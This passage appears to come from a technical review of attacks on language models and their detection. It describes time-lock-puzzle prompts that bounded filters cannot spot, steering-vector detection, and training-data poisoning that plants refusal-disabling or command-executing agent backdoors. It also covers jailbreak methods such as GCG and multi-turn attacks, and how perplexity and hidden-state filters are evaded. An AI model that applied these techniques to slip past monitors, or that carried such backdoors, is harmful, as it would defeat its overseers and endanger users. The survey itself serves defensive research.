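The proof uses the randomness in generated text. A program that writes prompts picks each token partly by chance, using random bits. Ball and colleagues give a method for choosing the tokens so that anyone with the program and the finished text can recover those bits. The attacker replaces the random bits with an encrypted instruction. Well-encrypted text looks random, so the resulting prompt reads like an innocent one from the same program. The specially built model recovers the bits, decrypts the instruction and follows it.

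A filter could do the same if it had the decryption key. To prevent this, the attacker locks the key in a time-lock puzzle, which takes a set amount of computation to solve. The puzzle is to compute

key = *r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*, where *n* = *p* × *q*

Here *p* and *q* are large secret primes, and "mod *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*. Without the primes, the only known method is to start with *r* and square *t* times in a row, and extra processors don't help. The attacker knows the primes and can first reduce the exponent 2^*t* to its remainder after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1).

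For example, if *p* = 3, *q* = 11, *r* = 2 and *t* = 5, repeatedly squaring *r* mod 33 gives 4, 16, 25, 31 and 4. The attacker instead divides 2⁵ = 32 by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1) = 20, keeps the remainder 12, and computes 2¹² mod 33, which is also 4. This shortcut is no faster with numbers this small, but it is much faster when *t* is in the billions. The attacker chooses *t* so that the model has time to finish the squarings but the filter doesn't.

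The theorem applies only when the filter is much faster than the model. The model needs time roughly proportional to *t* for each token, while the filter must run in less than about *t*^*ε*, for some constant *ε* below 1 that Ball and colleagues don't specify. If *ε* were ½ and the model took a trillion steps, the theorem would cover only filters limited to about a million. It therefore doesn't rule out an effective filter that is, say, a tenth of the model's size.

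A bigger limitation is that someone has to build the model to recover the coin tosses, solve the puzzle and recognise the result as one of a set of harmful prompts it already has. Ball and colleagues admit that this is contrived, but point out that contrived weaknesses have become real before, as in the 2016 theft of more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum contracts. Their argument is a good reason not to trust a filter in front of a model of unknown origin, but it doesn't show that filters must fail for an honestly trained model. Someone who attacks a commercial chatbot through prompts can't control how the company builds it.

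A stronger result holds with more cooperation from the model. If it shares a secret key with the attacker or comes with a public key, no polynomial-time filter can detect the malicious prompts, even one that runs for longer than the model. This version needs only standard encryption, not a time-lock puzzle.

Ball and colleagues also prove a version for filters on the model's output, but it defines harm as something a filter can recognise only by solving a puzzle. As they note, an output filter is easy to build where harm is easy to recognise, so their theorem doesn't rule out detecting a jailbreak that produces plainly readable instructions for a crime. It also doesn't cover a monitor inside the model, which might read the hidden instruction once the model has decrypted it. Apart from the question of adversarial prompts, *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*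 (2026) argues that some risk can remain when training only makes harmful outputs less likely and the filters have limited computation, though it doesn't conclude that alignment is impossible.

All these proofs assume that certain problems are hard, which mathematicians believe but haven't proved. A large quantum computer could factor *n* and break the puzzle above. Other time-lock puzzles may resist quantum computers, but Ball and colleagues leave open whether their main theorem works with those puzzles. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that AI companies have told US agencies about discoveries that affect some cryptography now in use, though the agencies see no immediate and widespread threat. A fast method for solving one of the assumed hard problems would invalidate the proofs that depend on that problem.

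### The best detector for a steering vector

Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, work out how well an observer could detect steering from the activations. They assume that the normal activation *h* for a given prompt varies around an average *μ* according to a bell curve in many dimensions. The covariance *S* is a table of how much each number in the activation varies and how the numbers vary together. Steering adds the vector *v* with strength *a*, which moves the average and leaves the spread unchanged:

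normal: *h* ~ N(*μ*, *S*)

steered: *h* ~ N(*μ* + *av*, *S*)

For any observed *h*, the detector compares how probable it is under each description. The logarithm of the ratio is

*a* × *v*′*S*⁻¹(*h* − *μ*) − ½*a*² × *v*′*S*⁻¹*v*

where *v*′ is *v* written as a row and *S*⁻¹ is the inverse of *S*. According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, the best detector at any given false-alarm rate raises an alarm when this ratio passes a threshold. Only the first term depends on *h*, so the detector needs to compute just one number, known as the matched filter:

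*s* = *v*′*S*⁻¹(*h* − *μ*)

Without steering, *s* averages zero. With steering, it averages *a* × *v*′*S*⁻¹*v*. Its standard deviation is √(*v*′*S*⁻¹*v*) in both cases, so the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, is

*d* = *a* × √(*v*′*S*⁻¹*v*)

The detection rate depends only on *d* and the false-alarm rate:

detection rate = Φ(*d* − *z*)

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*, and *z* is 1.645 when the false alarm rate is 5%. In the simplest case, *v* has length one and every number in the activation varies independently with a standard deviation of one, so *d* equals the strength *a*. The detector then catches Φ(1.355), or about 91%, of attacks at strength 3 and Φ(−0.645), or about 26%, at strength 1.

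Steering is harder to detect along directions in which activations already vary a lot. If the standard deviation along *v* were two instead of one, steering at strength 3 would give *d* = 1.5, and the detection rate would fall from 91% to 44%.

The detector must also be given the direction to check. Suppose it measures only the overall size of the deviation, |*h* − *μ*|², in a model with 4,096 numbers per activation. Without steering, this averages 4,096 and has a standard deviation of √(2 × 4,096), or about 90. For 5% false alarms, the threshold must be about 150 above the average. Steering adds only *a*² to the average, so the detector catches half of all attacks when *a*² is about 150, or at a strength of about 12.

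A defender might instead have a library of candidate directions. The table includes a case with 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, one of which is the attacker's. Testing each direction adds a chance of a false alarm, so the detector needs a higher threshold to keep the total false-alarm rate at 5%.

| Steering strength | Direction known | One of 1,000 candidates | Overall size only |
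|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 91% | 23% | 6% |
| 6 | over 99% | 98% | 11% |
| 12 | over 99% | over 99% | 47% |

A detection rate of 5% is no better than chance here, because the detector also flags 5% of normal activations. The library is far better at detecting attacks than a measurement of size, so defenders would gain a lot from collecting the directions that attackers are likely to use, such as those that suppress refusals.

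These figures are for a single activation. An attacker who steers every token gives the detector many activations to test. Nine independent observations at strength 1 are as informative as one at strength 3, but activations at neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the real gain would be smaller.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa acknowledge that real activations don't follow a bell curve exactly, but their experiments found that detection rises sharply with steering strength, as the formula predicts. The formula also treats normal activations as random, although the prompt and the weights completely determine them. The "noise" stands for the defender's uncertainty about what a normal activation should be. A defender with a clean copy of the model could run the same text through it and compare the activations directly. Without steering, they would differ only by small rounding errors, so even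 a weak steering vector should stand out, but this check requires running the model twice.

Steering therefore has no general mathematical guarantee of going undetected by an observer who can read the activations. The formula can't predict how strong a vector has to be to change the model's behaviour. If a strength of 1 is enough, even a defender who knows the direction can detect the attack from a single activation only about a quarter of the time.

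### What a hash check can and can't reveal

A defender with a trusted copy of the weights has a much simpler test for changes to stored weights. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string called a digest, often 256 bits long. The same file always gives the same digest, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with that digest. The publisher computes the digest of the original weights, and anyone who downloads them computes it again. If the digests match, the files are the same for all practical purposes, and if they differ, the file has changed, perhaps by only one bit.

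A hash check tests whether a model file is identical to the published one, so it requires no knowledge of what an attack looks like. It would detect even a backdoor of the kind that Goldwasser and colleagues prove undetectable, if someone added it to the weights after publication. This doesn't contradict their theorem, which concerns an auditor who has no clean copy of the model for comparison. Because a hash check doesn't distinguish malicious edits from harmless ones, a file that someone has compressed or fine-tuned for good reasons will also fail.

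The digest has to come from a source the attacker doesn't control, because someone who can replace both the weights and the published digest can make them match. Publishers can prevent this by signing the digest with a secret key. Goldwasser and colleagues also use digital signatures to hide a backdoor.

If the model was already poisoned when the publisher computed the digest, the check only confirms that the customer received the same poisoned model. In the earlier example, a digest from the dishonest company would not help the bank, because the original model contains the backdoor.

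Steering a model while it runs doesn't change the weight file, so the file's digest still matches. Hashing the rest of the software too would implement the check for extra files that Wang and Shu suggest, but it would miss a steering vector that an intruder adds in memory after the hashing.

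## Experiments on poisoned training data

Unlike an attacker who builds or edits the model, one who can only publish text succeeds only if a developer collects the text, trains on it and doesn't remove its effect in later training. Recent experiments have tested each step, and the results depend heavily on what the attacker wants the model to do.

### How examples turn into a backdoor

Pre-training data might include an attacker's documents, in which nonsense always follows a certain rare string. The model predicts these documents better if it learns to produce nonsense after the string, so training pushes it to do so. Ordinary documents almost never contain the string, so training on them does little to weaken this behaviour.

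To make a backdoor that switches off refusals, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, mixed three kinds of fine-tuning example: harmless requests paired with helpful answers, harmful requests paired with refusals, and harmful requests ending in a trigger, paired with harmful answers. The refusals help to hide the backdoor because the model learns from them to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger is present.

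### Why 250 documents were enough

Earlier experiments assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. On that assumption, larger models are harder to poison because developers train them on more text. Souly and colleagues successfully poisoned their largest model, which they trained on 260 billion tokens, with only 250 documents, whereas 0.1% of its training data would have been about 155,000 documents of the same length.

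The researchers pre-trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using training compute efficiently. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. A poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. They trained 72 models in total, including variations in the amount of clean data and three repeats of every run.

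The attack counted as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of data, and the attack worked about equally well. Extra clean data therefore seems to dilute the poison only weakly, even when the model stays the same size. This suggests that the earlier result was not a coincidence in which larger models learned from fewer examples while extra clean data diluted the poison. They suspect that success depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples, but also on how many training steps contain them, because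 the attack needed more examples when each poisoned step contained many of them.

Fine-tuning gave a similar result. For Llama 3.1 8B, they fitted this curve to the attack success rate:

success rate ≈ 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*b*)

Here *n* is the number of examples in the dataset and *b* is the number of poisoned ones. With 30 poisoned examples, the formula gives about 80% for a dataset of 1,000 and 76% for a dataset of 100,000, so a hundredfold increase in data lowers the figure by only four percentage points. Souly and colleagues caution that many other formulas would fit the same results.

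If the attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned documents, larger training sets offer more places to put them. However, the main experiment tested only one payload, gibberish, which disrupts a service but is obvious to anyone who sees it. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it during pre-training, whereas nobody can test a backdoor that disables refusals until the model has learned to refuse. They also resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model to test a backdoor that switches its output from English to German. There, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their percentage.

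In some poisoning attacks, the percentage of poisoned examples can matter more than the number. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told a "teacher" model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer ordinary questions briefly. They then removed every answer with a detectable reference to the target. Other models fine-tuned on the remaining answers still came to favour it, and 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. One likely reason is that this attack has no trigger in its basic form, so clean answers to ordinary questions pull the model away from the attacker's preference. When the trigger is a rare string, clean text has less effect because it rarely contains that string.

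### Planting a backdoor in a future agent

An agent is a language model connected to software that carries out its output as actions, such as running commands on a computer. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether poisoned pre-training data could make an agent later built from the model run an attacker's command. The command downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server, so the attacker can change the script long after the model's release.

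The experiments used models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which up to 0.1% was poison. Each model then went through three stages of clean training: supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers, direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs of better and worse answers, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, on command-line tasks that software can check.

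Hu and colleagues used two designs of poison, each combined with two kinds of trigger. "Demonstrations" were invented conversations in which the user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. "Declarations" were ordinary-looking documents, such as changelogs and forum answers, that stated as fact that the trigger calls for the command. One kind of trigger was a rare string, which the attacker must place somewhere the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear in a user's request without the attacker putting it there.

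The table gives the results for declarations in the 4-billion-parameter model at 0.1% poison, averaged over three training runs.

| After this stage | File path, at least once in 32 tries | File path, single try | Rare string, at least once in 32 tries | Rare string, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 30.2% | 3.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| SFT | 92.0% | 48.7% | 13.1% | 2.2% |
| DPO | 91.3% | 48.3% | 13.8% | 2.3% |
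| GRPO | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues emphasise the 92.7% figure, arguing that an agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for a widely used agent, but a single request containing the trigger has about a 51% chance of setting off the command, and this varied from 37% to 62% between training runs. For the rare string, a single request rarely sets off the command.

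Success rises after SFT because this clean training teaches the model the chat format used in the test, which makes the backdoor usable. Demonstrations worked much less well. After GRPO, the success rate in 32 tries was 3.2% for file paths and 0.0% for the rare string. Hu and colleagues suggest that later conversations overwrite a pattern of replies, whereas nothing in the later training contradicts a stated "fact". This explanation fits their results, but they didn't test it directly.

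The backdoor almost never fired by accident. On 300 ordinary command-line prompts, the poisoned models never produced the command after any of the three later training stages. When the researchers removed the rare string from test prompts, the models produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts. Unpoisoned models never produced it. Before the later training, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks and the clean one 58.3%, so these benchmarks wouldn't have revealed the poisoning either.

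How often a backdoor fires by mistake depends partly on its trigger. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) reports success rates above 94% in every configuration for backdoors planted in agents through fine-tuning. The backdoor fired on about 1% of 5,000 harmless queries when the trigger was one word, and on 0.3% or less when it combined two or more words.

The agent backdoor needed far more poisoned data than the gibberish backdoor. A poisoning rate of 0.1% amounted to roughly 500,000 documents. With 250 documents, the success rate after later training was 0% in every configuration Hu and colleagues tried. With 2,500, the rare string worked at least once in 32 tries on 1.4% of prompts, and in 0.07% of individual tries. They describe this as persistence because the same tasks without the trigger gave 0%. But the result comes from one training run, and 50,000 documents gave a lower rate,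 0.8%, so it is weak evidence that a few thousand documents give an attacker anything useful.

### What survives later training

Souly and colleagues removed their language-switching backdoor fairly easily by fine-tuning the poisoned models on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training. This brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. In a poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples reduced it to below 30%. Further pre-training on clean data also weakened the backdoor, but slowly.

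The corrective examples addressed the unwanted behaviour itself, which was answering in German, even though they didn't include the trigger. The clean training in Hu and colleagues' experiment taught the agent to use a command line but didn't discourage the attacker's particular command. This may explain much of the difference. If so, safety training is more likely to remove a backdoor whose payload resembles something developers already train against than one whose payload they didn't foresee.

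Poison without a trigger survives later training less well. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) poisoned models to prefer one company over a rival. At 0.1% poison, their 1.3-billion-parameter model chose the attacker's company 19.0 percentage points more often than a clean model did. Clean fine-tuning reduced that gap to 2.6 points. Their smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept more of the effect, with the gap falling from 18.6 points to 7.4. Hu and colleagues found instead that the effect lasted better in larger models. After all later training, their file-path trigger worked at least once in 32 tries on 13.1% of prompts in the smallest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. Together, these results don't support a general rule about whether larger models keep or lose poison.

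The agent backdoor transferred well to new inputs. After SFT, the success rate was 92.0% for file paths absent from the poison and 92.2% for paths included in it. The backdoor also worked in a chat format absent from the poison. It did not transfer to new tasks, because the model still produced the same fixed command. Hu and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could plant behaviour that adapts to the situation, such as writing a different security flaw into each program.

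Poisoned data can also transfer to other models without modification, because it is text. Unlike a steering vector, one published dataset could therefore affect many developers' models. Draganov and colleagues used answers written by Gemma 3 to make other models favour Ronald Reagan. The success rate was 96% for Qwen3 14B and 74% for Llama 3.1 8B, but only 6% for Gemma 4 12B. When the target was Catholicism, the rate was 38% for Gemma 4 and only 12% for Qwen3, so success depends on the target as well as the model.

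Of the 65 poisoning papers in the systematic review by Fendley and colleagues, only 23 tested whether the poison survives further fine-tuning, and only 20 tested whether it carries over to new tasks. All four papers in the review that tried to remove the poison by pruning suspicious weights or mixing in weights from the original model reported success.

### Filtering the data before training

Fendley and colleagues count 39 papers out of 65 that address detectability, meaning whether the poisoned text or the resulting model looks normal. The other 40% leave it out. Of the 65 papers, 35 address whether the attack withstands defences. The review's formulas for stealthiness average a score for how natural the text or how benign the model appears, and include no false-alarm rate.

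These papers most often test ONION, a defence that deletes words that make a sentence less fluent. Nearly all of the attacks withstand it, often because their triggers are whole phrases or a writing style. This resistance is weak evidence of stealth, since ONION targets out-of-place words and anyone designing a new attack can plan for it.

Newer tests set a fixed limit on the false-alarm rate. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) covers attacks in which someone publishes a benchmark together with poisoned data for improving scores on it. At a false-alarm rate of up to 5%, one filter that flags high-perplexity text caught 2.8% of poisoned examples on one task and none on the other two, which is worse than flagging examples at random.

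The perplexity filter did so badly because it flagged examples with high perplexity, while the poisoned examples had low perplexity. On a sentiment task, their median perplexity was 59, compared with 233 for clean examples. A second filter flags examples with high loss, meaning that the model predicts their answers badly. On two of the three tasks, almost every poisoned example had a lower loss than almost every clean one. A defender who knew to flag unusually low losses instead could have separated them nearly perfectly, but would first have had to train the model on the suspect data.

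Looking for low losses wouldn't always work, however. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) describes poisoning that teaches a model to refuse chosen requests. Removing the half of the training data with the highest loss removed 48% of the poisoned examples, about the same as removing half at random, so neither high nor low loss seems to be a useful sign of this kind of poison. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge also did badly, finding no poisoned examples in most configurations. The poisoned examples looked like ordinary questions and answers on the dataset's subject.

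Draganov and colleagues ran the hardest test of filters, trying 11 defences on the poisoned data. In one, they told a language model exactly how the attack worked and which target it promoted, then had it remove suspicious examples. In another, a different model paraphrased every answer. They also trained a classifier on labelled examples from the clean dataset and four poisoned ones, but it identified the source correctly only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. None of the defences reliably stopped the attack. The filters did stop more conventional poisoning, so the failure isn't simply due to weak filters. But the main experiments used datasets that were entirely poisoned, and an attacker who supplies all of a developer's fine-tuning data has much more control than one who adds a few hundred documents.

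Web data goes through much cruder filters, which developers use to remove spam, duplicates and badly written pages. Graf and colleagues simulated placing poisoned comments on web pages and ran the pages through the open-source filters behind Dolma 3, a public training dataset. The filters removed 94.5% of the pages whose poisoned comments survived text extraction, but they also removed 92.8% of the same pages with their natural comments, so they reduce the amount of poison mainly by discarding most pages.

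### Scanning the finished model

Someone who downloads a model usually can't inspect its training data, so they have to look for a backdoor in the model itself. Microsoft's "Trigger in the Haystack" scanner has the model generate text without a prompt, because it may reproduce poisoned examples it memorised. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. It did far better than the data filters, but 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 20%, the scanner would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on 13 clean models.

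How well the method works also depends on the kind of trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests the scanner's premise on a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter. The trigger was an obsessive way of writing about Harry Potter, with no fixed string to memorise. Only one of the 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have triggered it.

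Another approach is to search for an input that sets off the backdoor. *ToxScreen* (2026) compares four methods. One ranks a list of candidate strings by how often each produces the bad behaviour. It identified the planted trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but it requires the trigger to be on the list. The other three use gradients to construct a string. They never recovered the trigger and found general-purpose jailbreaks instead. Finding such a jailbreak shows that the model is vulnerable to jailbreaks but doesn't establish that anyone poisoned it.

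The scanner in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) examines a model's weights directly, and it flagged every backdoored model in its tests. The paper's example backdoor makes a small fine-tuned model agree with whatever answer the user suggests, right or wrong. However, the scanner also flagged two of six clean models trained with a different learning rate, the setting that controls how far each training step moves the weights. After the researchers rescaled its scores, it flagged none of the six. Six models is a small test, and the correction needs to work on models from unfamiliar sources because a company that downloads a model may not know its learning rate.

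These scanners can often detect poisoned models in practice, but they can't yet determine with confidence whether an arbitrary model is poisoned, especially when the trigger is a topic or a style.

### The attacker's bill and the victim's

Wang and Shu's objection that poisoning requires expensive fine-tuning doesn't apply to someone who poisons public data, because the victim pays for the training. By the usual formula, training Souly and colleagues' largest model takes

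6 × 13 billion × 260 billion ≈ 2 × 10²² FLOPs

or about 20 billion TFLOPs. The attacker needs 420,000 tokens of poison. If a model with 8 billion parameters wrote all of them, that would take about 7,000 TFLOPs, or one three-millionth of the training run. Random gibberish doesn't even require a language model.

The agent backdoor costs more because the poison, at 0.1% of the corpus, is about 100 million tokens, which Hu and colleagues generated with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Pre-training their 4-billion-parameter model took four and a half days on 16 H200 processors, or about 1,700 processor-hours, and the three later stages took about 100 more. In a real attack, the developer would pay for the training, and would pay nearly as much without the poison.

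Getting poisoned text into a training set may be harder than writing it. In 2023, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues estimated in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that $60 would have been enough to poison 0.01% of either of two large image datasets. These datasets were lists of web addresses with captions, and some of the domain names had expired. Anyone who bought those names could choose what later downloads retrieved from them. The estimate is now mainly of historical interest, and it applies only to datasets that developers distribute as links.

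Graf and colleagues provide a more recent estimate for public comments. They multiplied the probabilities that a page has comments (3.4%), that a comment survives text extraction (71.9%), and that the page passes the filters (5.5%), which gives 0.13%. An attacker trying pages at random would therefore need to try about 190,000 to get 250 poisoned pages into the training data. An attacker who skipped pages without comments would need to post about 6,300 comments. At the same rates, the 500,000 documents of the agent backdoor would take more than 12 million comments, which would be very conspicuous.

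Even the figure of 6,300 is probably too favorable to the attacker. The comments in Graf and colleagues' simulation averaged fewer than 40 words, while Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. Nobody has shown that 250 short comments would work as well. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real websites, and they note that protections against automated posting could reduce the number of usable pages.

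An attacker who wants to know beforehand whether the poison will work must also train a model to test it. Hu and colleagues found their more effective design by training many poisoned models, and results on small models didn't reliably predict how strong the backdoor would be in larger ones. Attackers can now copy published designs without repeating those experiments, but they would still have to guess how a particular developer filters its data and trains its models.

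## Experiments on malicious prompts

An attacker who uses prompts can read the model's reply, change a few words and try again within seconds, whereas one who poisons training data may wait months to find out whether it worked. Xu and colleagues catalogue 34 published methods of producing a jailbreak. What a defender can detect depends largely on which method the attacker used.

### Where jailbreak prompts come from

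The simplest method is a fixed template, such as a role-play or a half-finished piece of code, with a gap for the harmful request. Using a template takes almost no computation, and anyone can copy it. But every attack repeats the same wording, so a provider who has seen the template once can search for it.

Other methods use a second language model to rewrite the request. It reads the target's refusal, tries a different approach, and repeats this until the target complies. Xu and colleagues estimate that such methods can produce more than 100 prompt variants for a single request, compared with fewer than ten for the simplest templates. The finished prompt reads like ordinary prose, so the provider has no fixed wording to search for, but it may notice a series of similar requests that the model refused.

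In a multi-turn attack, the user approaches the harmful subject gradually. Each message can look harmless, and the model's own earlier answers become part of the text it continues. A filter that checks one message at a time may miss the attack because the evidence is spread across the conversation. Xu and colleagues think these attacks also exploit a gap in safety training, which mostly uses short exchanges.

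Gradient search doesn't try to produce readable text at all. The best-known version is GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), the attack that Wang and Shu compared with steering. It adds a suffix *s* to a harmful request *x* and looks for the tokens that make an agreeable opening *y* as probable as possible:

maximise *p*(*y* | *x* + *s*)

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) searches for a suffix that makes the model more likely to begin its reply to a harmful request by agreeing, because a model that begins this way will often continue. It uses the model's gradients to estimate which replacement tokens would raise this probability, tests a batch of them, keeps the best and repeats. The search requires the weights, so the attacker runs it on a private copy of some model and leaves no trail of refused requests with a provider. The resulting suffix usually looks like gibberish.

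Researchers still use GCG as a standard attack, and it was the starting point for many later methods. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (Zhe, Tan and colleagues, 2026) lists several successors. Some improve the gradient search, while others replace it, for example with genetic algorithms.

### Measuring how improbable a prompt looks

Perplexity filters are designed to catch gibberish. If a language model gives the *n* tokens of a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the text's perplexity is

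(1/*p*₁ × 1/*p*₂ × … × 1/*p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

If a model gave every token a probability of one in twenty, the perplexity would be 20. A GCG suffix has a very high perplexity because each token is hard to predict from the ones before it. A common version of the perplexity filter, which *SALLIE* (2026) includes as a baseline, scores prompts with GPT-2, an old model with only 124 million parameters.

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, replace the language model with a table of counts. They counted how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in about a trillion tokens of text, and estimate probabilities as

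*p*(*b* after *a*) = number of times *b* follows *a* ÷ number of times *a* occurs

They also add one to the count of every pair, so that a pair missing from the text has a very low probability rather than zero. The filter rejects a prompt if any run of eight tokens, which contains seven pairs, has a perplexity above 38,276. This means that the geometric mean of the seven pairs' probabilities is below one in 38,276. Boreiko and colleagues chose this threshold to let through 99.9% of ordinary text.

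The experiments covered five attacks on ten open models, using 300 harmful requests from the standard HarmBench set. Without the filter, GCG succeeded 28% of the time on average, and a random search for a suffix inside a fixed template succeeded 89% of the time. Three methods designed to produce fluent text succeeded 10% to 22% of the time. The filter stopped almost all the GCG and random-search prompts but had little effect on the fluent ones. But attacks adapted to the filter succeeded nearly as often as before, averaging 24% with GCG and 82% with random search.

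A stricter threshold blocks more attacks but also rejects more ordinary text. When the filter let through only 95% of ordinary text, even random search adapted to the filter struggled to exceed a 25% success rate on Llama 2 7B. But a service that rejected 5% of ordinary text would soon lose its users.

The filter also has a problem with some languages other than English, the main language of the text used for the counts. Boreiko and colleagues translated the 300 harmful requests and found that the filter rejected 0.3% of them in English and none in Chinese, but 29% in German, 38% in French and 69% in Finnish. The filter doesn't measure harm, so it would probably reject harmless requests in French at a similar rate.

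### Reading the model's hidden states

A filter can also examine the model's hidden states, which are its activations as it processes the prompt. The model has to identify the subject of a disguised request to answer it, so the activations may reveal a harmful subject that the wording conceals.

*SALLIE* describes two simple designs. One averages the hidden states of known attacks and of harmless prompts, which gives a reference point for each group to compare new prompts with. The other trains a classifier on the hidden state *h* at the prompt's last token. It learns a weight for each number in *h* and computes

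score = *w* · *h* + *b*

and the filter blocks the prompt if the score passes a threshold. A classifier this simple is called a linear probe. It takes very little computation, since the model has to compute *h* anyway.

According to *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026), jailbreaks and harmless prompts become reliably separable in a model's early layers. That experiment used jailbreaks that people had shared online, and none from GCG or from methods in which a second model rewrites the request. Early separation may also have little to do with harm. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a probe on an early layer was better at telling two harmless collections of text apart than at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, which suggests that it was largely detecting the topic. A probe on a middle layer was much better at detecting harmful prompts, and scored a randomly chosen harmful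 prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one about 93% of the time.

Xu and colleagues compared a hidden-state filter with four other defences in Security Cube, their test suite for jailbreaks. The suite covers 13 attacks and ten models released between 2023 and 2025, and the researchers made more than 48,000 attempts in total, using 200 requests from HarmBench. They tested the defences on two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and measured

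defence success = (attack success without the defence − attack success with it) ÷ attack success without it

The table gives this figure for Mistral and then for Llama.

| Defence | How it works | Average over 13 attacks | Several-turn attack (ActorBreaker) | Translated requests (Multijail) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden State Guard | Checks the hidden states | 88% / 92% | 32% / 46% | 20% / 49% |
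| CircuitBreaker | Fine-tunes the model | 71% / 77% | 63% / 24% | 86% / 78% |
| LlamaGuard | Checks the text with a second model | 69% / 58% | 21% / 52% | 87% / 72% |
| SelfReminder | Adds safety instructions | 31% / 91% | 15% / 62% | 78% / 95% |
| Aligner | Rewrites the answer | 45% / 39% | 65% / 2% | 34% / 51% |

The hidden-state filter stopped at least 96% of otherwise successful attempts for 11 of the 13 attacks, on both models. The exceptions were ActorBreaker, which spreads the request over several turns, and Multijail, which translates it into another language. Even with the filter, ActorBreaker succeeded in about half of its attempts on Mistral. The filter may have learned to recognize harm mainly from single English messages, though Xu and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

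LlamaGuard was good at catching the translated requests that the hidden-state filter missed, but on Llama it stopped none of the successful prompts from PAIR, a method in which a second model rewrites the request. Combining LlamaGuard with the hidden-state filter would therefore make sense. Attacks spread over several turns would remain a problem, since no defence stopped even half of ActorBreaker's successes on both models.

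Attackers can drastically lower a hidden-state filter's detection rate by optimising their prompts against it. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, the middle-layer probe blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts but none of 300 adapted ones.

Security Cube also provides little information about false alarms. Xu and colleagues checked that the hidden-state filter didn't reduce accuracy on tasks such as arithmetic, logic and questions about American football, but these tasks don't resemble dangerous requests. Harmless questions about sensitive subjects are a harder test. The middle-layer probe's threshold was meant to block 1% of general instructions, but it blocked 26% of the harmless prompts in a safety benchmark. An operator therefore has to set the threshold using the service's own traffic.

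*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares classifiers whose thresholds were all set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. A linear probe resisted jailbreaks almost as well as a separate classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, although it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The best system combined the probe with a small separate classifier, and it outperformed a system that used only separate classifiers and needed more compute. Detecting jailbreaks can therefore take little compute for a provider who can read the model's activations.

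### Success, transfer and cost in Security Cube

The next table collects Xu and colleagues' measurements for each attack. "Success" is the average success rate over the ten models, each attacked directly. "After transfer" is the success rate when they built the prompts on one model and tried them unchanged on another. The token counts are for attacks on Llama 3 8B and include the tokens used by the target and any helper model.

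| Attack | Main method | Success | After transfer | Transfer ratio | Tokens per attack | Variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | Rewriting, inside another task | 67% | 32.3% | 0.43 | 5,682 | 0.44 |
| ActorBreaker | Several turns | 61% | 30.6% | 0.62 | 81,789 | 0.15 |
| LLM-Adaptive | Template and random search | 58% | 43.4% | 0.46 | 444,005 | 0.03 |
| CodeAttacker | Code template | 55% | 18.0% | 0.42 | 889 | 0.06 |
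| GPTFuzzer | Varied templates | 52% | 7.8% | 0.31 | 15,959 | 0.24 |
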